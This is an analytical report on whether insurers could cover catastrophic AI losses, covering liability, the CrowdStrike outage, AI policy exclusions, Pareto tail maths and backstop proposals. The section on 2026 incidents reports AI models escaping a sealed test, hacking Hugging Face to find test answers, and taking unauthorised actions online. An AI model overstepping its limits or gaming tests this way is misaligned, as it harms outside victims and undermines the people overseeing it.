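If 10,000 clinics used the same model, their insurers could face 10,000 groups of claims and recover very little from the developer. Patients never signed the contract that caps the developer's liability, so the cap would not normally stop them from suing the developer directly. But they could collect only what the developer's assets and insurance could pay, and even the largest developers can get only hundreds of millions of dollars in insurance. The limits on the clinics' own policies would cap insurers' losses, as policy limits capped business-interruption payouts in 2020.

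The law makes some of these claims difficult. According to CSIS, an injured person in Britain generally has to prove negligence, and courts have not yet settled what counts as reasonable care in developing or using AI. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software and AI systems as products, but CSIS doubts that they will lead to many more successful claims before 2030.

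Insurers can pay a large loss more easily when the claims are spread over many years. Three months of pandemic closures could have cost them $165–246 billion in claims from small American firms, nearly all of it due within a few months. If the same sum came from lawsuits settled evenly over ten years, it would cost $16–25 billion a year. American property and casualty insurers earned $66.2 billion in 2019, so they could probably pay that annual amount without exhausting their capital.

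An insurer facing years of lawsuits can raise premiums and stop covering the risk before most payments fall due. In a lockdown, it would have to pay claims while its investments were falling. Slow claims can still bankrupt insurers, as asbestos claims did. Some BI policyholders also waited for an answer after 2020, because some courts were still interpreting the policies years later.

The difference is smaller if a model stops working. A company with suitable cover could claim for its own lost income without proving that the developer was negligent, and thousands of other companies might claim on the same day. The claims would arise much as they do from a closure order, though the outage would probably be much shorter.

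### What happened in the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and closing businesses. Although this was a conventional software failure, it is the best available test of the claim that the failure of a shared technology could overwhelm insurers.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which monitors online services and sells insurance against their failure, expected cyber policies to cover 10–20% of that, or $0.54–1.08 billion. Many companies had to bear a large first part of any loss themselves, and their policy limits were low compared with what an outage could cost.

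CyberCube estimated claims on the whole cyber insurance market at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. This was potentially the worst single loss in about 20 years of cyber insurance. Even $1.5 billion was less than a tenth of the $16 billion in yearly cyber premiums, and less than 0.1% of the capital of the world's property and casualty insurers. Gorelick (2024) reported that, according to two forecasts, the vast majority of the damage would be uninsured.

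Total losses exceeded $5.4 billion because smaller companies and other countries also had losses. Trout and colleagues cite estimates in the tens of billions of dollars for the United States alone. Economic losses were therefore much larger than insured losses, as in 2020, but this time many policies covered the event and paid only part of the loss.

The damage also varied by industry. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that about one in four Fortune 500 companies had a disruption, at an average cost of $43.6 million each. Cyber Daily gives the shares for several industries, and the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* lists the largest losses.

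| Industry | Share of companies affected | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 100% | $0.86 billion |
| Health care | About 75% | $1.94 billion |
| Banking | About 75% | $1.15 billion |
| Retail | 43% | Not given |
| Other transport | 40% | Not given |
| Manufacturing | 5% | Not given |

After the CrowdStrike outage, an insurer that covered only airlines would have received a claim from almost every customer with suitable cover, while one that covered only manufacturers would have received very few. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) concludes that insurers can still spread their risk by covering industries that depend on different suppliers. Parametrix's chief executive, Jonathan Hatzor, said the outage showed the "boundaries" of a systemic cyber loss as well as its possible extent.

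CSIS argues that AI is different because a cyber breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software, while a defect in a foundation model has no such limit. But CSIS also cites the CrowdStrike failure, which did reach many companies through shared software, as an example of the pattern it fears from AI. Private insurers paid the resulting claims easily.

An AI outage would need to be far larger than the CrowdStrike outage to threaten the whole insurance industry. If insurers paid 10–20% of the losses, as Parametrix estimated for CrowdStrike, claims would equal $1.6 trillion of capital only after economic losses of $8–16 trillion. That is about 1,500 to 3,000 times what the CrowdStrike outage cost the large American companies. Insurers that sell a lot of cyber cover could fail much sooner, and the insured share of losses could grow if companies bought higher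 limits.

The CrowdStrike outage is a weaker guide to losses from AI models that give wrong answers. Companies notice when their computers stop working, and most recovered from the outage within days. A hidden error in a model's answers could influence decisions for months and harm people who had never dealt with the developer. But the outage does illustrate how hard it can be to recover losses from a supplier. The Society of Actuaries quotes a CNN report that CrowdStrike's customers might recover "a mere fraction" of the damages they claimed.

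### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had moved through its systems for most of four days. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its models. CSIS explains that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards on some models and was testing their hacking skills in a sealed environment. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*.

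Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In July, the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware attack in which a person chose the target and an AI agent carried out the rest. Insurance Business also cites a May 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, on 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their instructions or intended purpose.

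CSIS concludes that none of the summer's escapes caused substantial harm, and none led to mass claims. The escapes showed that AI agents can attack a company without a person directing each step, which makes the cyberattack scenario more plausible. But each attack had only one or a few victims, so the attacks provide little evidence about how correlated the losses from an AI catastrophe would be.

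The Hugging Face case also shows how a dispute over liability might begin. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that set out who would pay. It asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for the wider community's defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account. Hugging Face's own insurance might not have paid either, because some cyber policies refer to the actions of a "user", and it is unclear whether that includes an AI agent.

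Trout and colleagues found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. They caution that the data are noisy, and they think the largest individual losses are growing. An insurer can learn little from a falling average rate about the risk of a rare defect that could affect thousands of firms, just as it would have learned little about the losses of 2020 from 30 years without a lockdown.

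### Exclusions and silent AI cover

Insurers have started to exclude AI before any such catastrophe. But in March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was still silent, meaning that policies neither named nor excluded it. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this silent exposure was concentrated in four kinds of policy: cyber, general liability, cover for faulty technology services, and cover for lawsuits against company directors. The 90% is a share of exposure, so it does not show how much insurers could owe.

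In a Geneva Association survey of 600 business insurance customers in six countries, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms thought their existing policies covered generative AI. They may be right in many cases, but they cannot be sure until an insurer or a court interprets the wording. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not address AI clearly in September 2026.

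In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for American general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

- CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage, and advertising claims such as defamation if they arise from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the advertising claims.
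- CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage under cover for a company's products and completed work.

CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators approved over 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG, for example, obtained that option while saying it had no plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Jergler that the filings probably mean many insurers will adopt the exclusions soon.

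Some insurers have gone further than the standard wording. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could remove cover even if the policyholder denied using it. According to the law firm Fenwick, others have narrowed their cover less visibly, through new definitions and application questions. The number of formal exclusions may therefore understate how much cover businesses have lost.

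The regulatory filings are better evidence of what changed in 2026 than a table that CSIS also presents to show that insurers are retreating from AI risks. The table compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of insurance, and about 80% of its 112 entries are marked "excluded". However, it adapts work that Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions, and many entries pair a risk with insurance that was never meant to cover it, such as patent infringement with employment liability insurance.

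The new wording will cause disputes of its own. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that approves thousands of defective products before anyone notices. The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses". The manufacturer could argue that the system only sorts good products from bad, and the insurer that each decision is a response.

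The standard exclusions also would not apply to much of Kalinich's scenario. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage. If a defective model gave thousands of firms bad financial advice, their customers would lose money but suffer no injury or property damage, so most claims would fall under professional liability or technology policies. Insurers would need separate exclusions for those policies. The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

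Like the virus exclusion of 2006, these exclusions can protect insurers from a future catastrophe but cannot reduce what it costs everyone else.

Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower approach. Insurers would cover a company's own AI failures but exclude losses that originate in a defect introduced by the model's developer, since such a defect could affect thousands of customers at once. To apply this exclusion, an insurer would have to trace an error to its source, which would require detailed records of what the AI did. Many companies do not yet keep them.

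## Would a privately reinsured layer for AI catastrophe matter?

An AI catastrophe as costly as the lockdowns of 2020 might destroy $4.5 trillion of output. If private insurers and reinsurers covered the first $50 billion, roughly the most that Trout and colleagues expect them to cover for one event, they would pay 1.1% of the loss. Their share would be between 0.9% and 1.7% under the corrected range for lost output in 2020, $2.9–5.4 trillion. Governments, the victims and the developers would bear the rest, so a private layer looks almost irrelevant.

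That conclusion assumes that only the trillion-dollar disaster matters, although smaller disasters may be far more common. It also assumes that insurers can pay for a catastrophe but cannot make it less likely.

### How much cover can AI developers buy?

A $50 billion layer is far more cover than any AI developer can buy today. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, and CSIS was still using that figure in August 2026. That cover would pay 0.007% of a $4.5 trillion loss. Among specialist insurers serving companies that build or use AI products, Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, but only if insurers pool their data and agree on safety standards.

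Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC and led that report, also estimated how much cover commercial insurers could provide in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout puts the most property and casualty cover that any company holds at $20 billion. Insurers told Trout they might sell a leading AI developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Trout expects hardly anyone would sell much more than $500 million.

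Developers could probably afford more cover. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A $50 billion layer would cost $3–5 billion a year at a premium of 6–10% of the limit, although insurers would surely charge a higher rate for that much cover.

Insurers have the capital too, since $50 billion is only about 6% of what the world's reinsurers hold. But they would risk it on a handful of similar companies with almost no record of losses. Existing policies also leave out much of what people fear from AI. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

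### What share of expected losses would the layer pay?

The 1% figure is the layer's share of one enormous loss. The layer could cover a much larger share of the expected loss, which counts disasters of every size.

Suppose every AI catastrophe costs at least $1 billion, and the losses follow a Pareto distribution, which statisticians use when a few very large cases make up much of the total. The chance that a catastrophe costs more than x is (m/x)^a, where m is the $1 billion minimum and a is the tail index. If a is 2, doubling x cuts this chance to a quarter. If a is 1.1, doubling x cuts it to just under half, so very large losses are much more common.

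As long as a is above 1, the average catastrophe costs am/(a − 1). A layer that pays everything up to K pays on average:

m + m[1 − (m/K)^(a − 1)]/(a − 1)

Dividing this by the average cost gives the layer's share of the expected loss:

Share = 1 − (1/a)(m/K)^(a − 1)

This example assumes that a catastrophe costs at least $1 billion and that the layer covers losses up to $50 billion. With a tail index of 2, the average catastrophe costs $2 billion and the layer pays $1.98 billion on average, or 99% of the cost. With a tail index of 1.1, the average cost rises to $11 billion and the layer pays $4.2 billion on average, or 39%.

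| Tail index (a) | Catastrophes costing over $50 billion | Catastrophes costing over $1 trillion | Layer's share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1 million | 99% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 32,000 | 91% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 4,000 | 62% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 74 | 1 in 2,000 | 39% |
| 1.05 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 1,400 | 22% |

Even in the last row, the layer fully covers more than 98% of catastrophes. The few that exceed it are large enough to account for most of the expected loss. Insurers could therefore pay every claim for decades while carrying less than half the risk.

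The Pareto distribution has no upper limit, so the lower rows understate the layer's share. With a tail index of 1.1, 29% of the expected loss comes from damage beyond $100 trillion, which is more than the world produced in 2019. If losses could not exceed $100 trillion, the layer's share would rise from 39% to 54%.

OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would absorb much less of the loss. Every catastrophe in this example costs at least $1 billion, so the cover would pay its full limit each time. That $300 million is 15% of the expected loss if the tail index is 2, and under 3% if it is 1.1.

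### Why nobody knows the tail index

A statistician needs a record of large losses to estimate a tail index. Very few AI losses have exceeded $1 billion, and the best known, Anthropic's copyright settlement, was not a catastrophe in this sense.

Even a long record of losses would leave the tail index uncertain. The standard error of an estimated tail index is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses. If 100 AI catastrophes gave an estimate of 1.1, the standard error would be 0.11, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.9 to 1.3. The layer would pay 76% of the expected loss if the index were 1.3. If it were 0.9, the expected loss would be infinite unless something limited the damage, and the formula would no longer apply.

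Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. They see signs that the most harmful incidents are getting worse, from Air Canada's chatbot error in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They describe this as a thickening tail but do not estimate a tail index. The examples do not establish that the tail is thickening, because the tail index would stay the same if every loss became ten times larger.

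Cyber insurance has a longer record than AI insurance, yet estimates of its worst case still differ widely. Trout lists seven, ranging from about $24 billion in insured US losses to $1.1 trillion in US economic losses over five years. Trout thinks the estimates might agree to within a factor of ten if they all measured the same thing. Even a tenfold difference would matter, because a $50 billion layer would cover all of a $50 billion loss but only a tenth of a $500 billion one.

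Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest asking insurers to estimate losses from disasters that have not happened. The US Treasury already does this for terrorism. Each year it describes a hypothetical attack in detail and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to calculate what they and the government would pay. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane crash into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Estimated losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run.

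A similar exercise for AI would help insurers find out which of their policies might pay in the same disaster. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, which would make them harder to model than a single attack. Insurers also could not estimate the tail index, which depends on how often large losses happen compared with small ones, from the exercise, because they would be estimating only the cost of an event that the Treasury had chosen.

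### Can insurers make AI developers more careful?

A small private layer might matter mainly because AI developers can reduce the risk being insured. They decide what to train, how thoroughly to test it and who may use it, whereas a restaurant owner cannot prevent a lockdown. If a $4.5 trillion catastrophe has a 1% chance per year and an insurer's inspections reduce that to 0.98%, the expected loss falls by $900 million a year. That is more than the $500 million a year that a $50 billion layer would pay out on average. Prevention is also worth more than a payout of the same size, because a payout only moves the loss to someone else.

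An insurer gains much less from prevention than society does. Halving the 1% chance of a catastrophe would save society $22.5 billion a year, but would save an insurer with a $50 billion layer only $250 million. That could still pay for many inspectors. An insurer with a $500 million layer would save just $2.5 million, so a larger layer gives the insurer more reason to invest in prevention, even if the payouts themselves do not matter. The insurer also gains nothing from limiting the damage once it exceeds the layer.

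The price of insurance alone is unlikely to change what developers do. Cover of $500 million would cost $30–50 million a year, at most 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion. Even halving the premium in return for better safety would hardly affect its plans. The conditions of cover could influence developers much more, especially if the law required cover, because an insurer could then refuse to insure a model until the developer had fixed a problem. Trout notes that cyber insurers already require some customers to use multi-factor authentication, and suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

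Nuclear power is the best precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool with a monopoly on liability cover for reactors, inspects each site and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once per 20,000. The later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure. Premiums include a charge for capital, but even a fourfold or fivefold markup would not explain a fiftyfold difference.

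Nuclear operators also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and an institute that inspects its members' plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how, after one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the federal regulator. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout and colleagues also describe how malpractice insurers and American anaesthesiologists pooled their claims records and worked out safer practices. The insurers gave discounts of 15–25% to doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

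Cyber insurance is the main evidence on the other side. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to improve security. According to CSIS, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required few security measures and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. Leung and colleagues cite other research that describes cyber insurers as de facto regulators because they turn disputed risks into standards for customers, but setting standards does not necessarily make anyone safer.

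Trout replies that insurers can discourage risky activity even if they price risk crudely. If premiums rise with the scale of a developer's operations, the developer has a reason to expand more slowly, but the reason is weak while premiums are such a small part of revenue.

Differences between the cyber and AI insurance markets give Trout's argument stronger support. Many cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers, so a strict insurer loses business, and rivals can copy its safety research for free. A single insurer covering the few large frontier AI developers would have neither problem. However, Trout concedes that a monopoly insurer might oppose higher safety standards if they made its customers liable for more.

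The fall in nuclear accidents also cannot show how much insurers achieved on their own, because the government could close an unsafe plant and every operator knew that one accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. An AI insurer might have no comparable regulator behind it.

AI insurers would also have trouble judging what they inspect. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by Gallagher Re, which found that limited access to the most powerful models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Most people with the relevant expertise work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators do, though those engineers would be inspecting companies that might later employ them.

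AIUC has begun to test the idea on companies that build products with other developers' models. It insures them only if they meet its safety standard, and outside evaluators check every quarter that they do. But nobody has yet shown that these checks reduce losses. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* also reports that some in the industry see AIUC's warnings as part of a campaign to sell AI cover.

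### What would the proposals do with a private layer?

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a scheme without private insurers. Developers would pay the government a compulsory fee each time they trained a very large model, and the government would cover the disasters that insurers cannot. The fee would depend on the computing power used and on the risk as estimated in a regular survey of experts, including some who work for the developers.

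Developers would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would counter this with the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If most of the others are honest, an expert with no other motive earns the most by being honest too. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

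The survey would still combine opinions about something nobody has measured. If the experts put the yearly chance of a $4.5 trillion loss at 0.1%, the fees would need to total $4.5 billion a year. At 1%, they would need to be $45 billion, almost half the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

In a paper on nuclear power, Trout proposes keeping private insurers and making their cover compulsory. Developers alone would be liable for a catastrophe, up to a cap, whether or not they were at fault. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make them any more careful. But Trout later estimated that insurers could cover only about $20 billion for one company, so under a $200 billion cap the developer would have to pay the other $180 billion.

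The 2025 article makes a more modest proposal, under which the government would require each leading developer to hold at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and bar it from insuring itself through a captive. CSIS reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives. Since ordinary insurers would probably not sell this much cover, Trout wants the developers to form a mutual. If they refused, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

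CSIS recommends a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which created three layers of cover for nuclear accidents. Insurers now cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry shares the next $13 billion or so, and the government provides the third layer. CSIS attributes a sketch of an AI scheme with similar figures to Trout and colleagues, but they give those figures only for nuclear power and propose no amounts for AI.

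CSIS wants Congress to prepare the law for a backstop but wait for loss data before committing money. Two legal scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect a private AI insurance market to develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. CSIS is too optimistic, because a promise of rescue can make developers less careful even if the government never pays. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has had this kind of effect.

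The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed a $1.4 billion claim until January 2024 because the insurers argued that the attack was an act of war.

A backstop could be more useful for keeping insurance available than for paying claims. Trout and colleagues put the total loss from the September 11 attacks at $150 billion, of which deaths and property damage made up only $56 billion. They attribute most of the rest to fear, but insurers added to the losses by withdrawing terrorism cover, which grounded aircraft and stopped construction projects whose lenders required the cover. Rosanes notes that insurers restricted cover until governments stepped in. This is a good argument for a backstop but a weaker one for the private layer beneath it, because private insurers withdrew the cover.

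Developers could also get cover from investors through catastrophe bonds, as Reti and Weil (2026) propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. The bonds would pay for a developer's liabilities after an AI disaster. Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a further 8–12% (four to six times the expected loss) for taking such an uncertain risk. A developer would therefore pay 10–14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350–500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

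Developers that scored higher on an independent index of safety practices would pay lower premiums. The incentive would be small at first. Each developer would have $70–100 million of cover, so moving from the top of the price range to the bottom would save it $3–4 million a year. By comparison, Reti and Weil say that developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety and compliance.

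The bonds would also need a clear trigger. Paying out only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would be quick to confirm but hard to define in advance. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when the event occurs and releasing it after a court ruling. They add that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk might be higher than developers assume. But investors might also stay away because they didn't trust the trigger.

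| Proposal | Private money | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| State indemnity (Trout) | None, apart from developers' fees | 0% |
| Catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) | $350–500 million, perhaps $3–5 billion later | 0.04–0.05%, perhaps 0.3–0.5% later |
| Compulsory cover, ideally from a mutual (Trout) | $2 billion or more per developer | 0.2% or more |
| Federal backstop (CSIS), if it copied the nuclear layers | $13.5 billion | 1.4% |
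| Capped liability (Trout) | Up to $200 billion, about $20 billion of it insured | Up to 20%, about 2% of it insured |

### What if the disaster also ruins the developers?

A trillion-dollar AI disaster could leave the developers almost worthless if customers abandoned their models, regulators shut them down or investors sold their shares. Insurers' investments would lose value too. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, since the release of ChatGPT, AI companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

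Capped liability works badly in this case because the developer's $180 billion share would have to come from assets that had just lost most of their value. Victims might receive little more than the insured $20 billion.

The second nuclear layer has a similar weakness, because the industry pays for it after an accident. Owners of undamaged reactors can keep selling electricity and pay their share over time. AI developers might have no such income if governments shut down every similar model, leaving only the insurers' first $500 million. Some scholars want the rest of the AI industry to pay whatever a bankrupt developer cannot, but that plan would fail for the same reason.

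A mutual could avoid this problem by collecting money in advance and investing it outside the AI industry. If five developers each paid in $1 billion a year, the fund would hold $50 billion after ten years, before interest, which would cover 5% of a $1 trillion loss. After one year, it would hold only $5 billion. It would also have very few members, so a weakness shared by all their models could exhaust the fund at once.

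Catastrophe bonds are the most secure private option, because investors hand over the money in advance. But investors would want a high return, because they would lose the money just as AI shares were falling. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

Once the developers had failed, only a government could borrow enough to pay most of a trillion-dollar loss, as governments borrowed to support businesses in 2020. But Trout points out that no government could compensate anyone for human extinction, so only prevention can help with the very worst outcomes.

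The possibility of bankruptcy also weakens a developer's financial incentive to be careful. If a $50 billion disaster would bankrupt a company, a $1 trillion disaster would cost it no more, so the threat of a larger lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent the worse disaster. A yearly charge still matters to the company because it has to pay while it is in business and can still change its plans.

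A private insurer would base its premium on the losses in its own layer and ignore any damage above it. To make developers pay for the largest risks, the government would have to charge for the part it carries. The nuclear programme charged such fees and has earned the American government a modest surplus. But according to Trout, the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower them.
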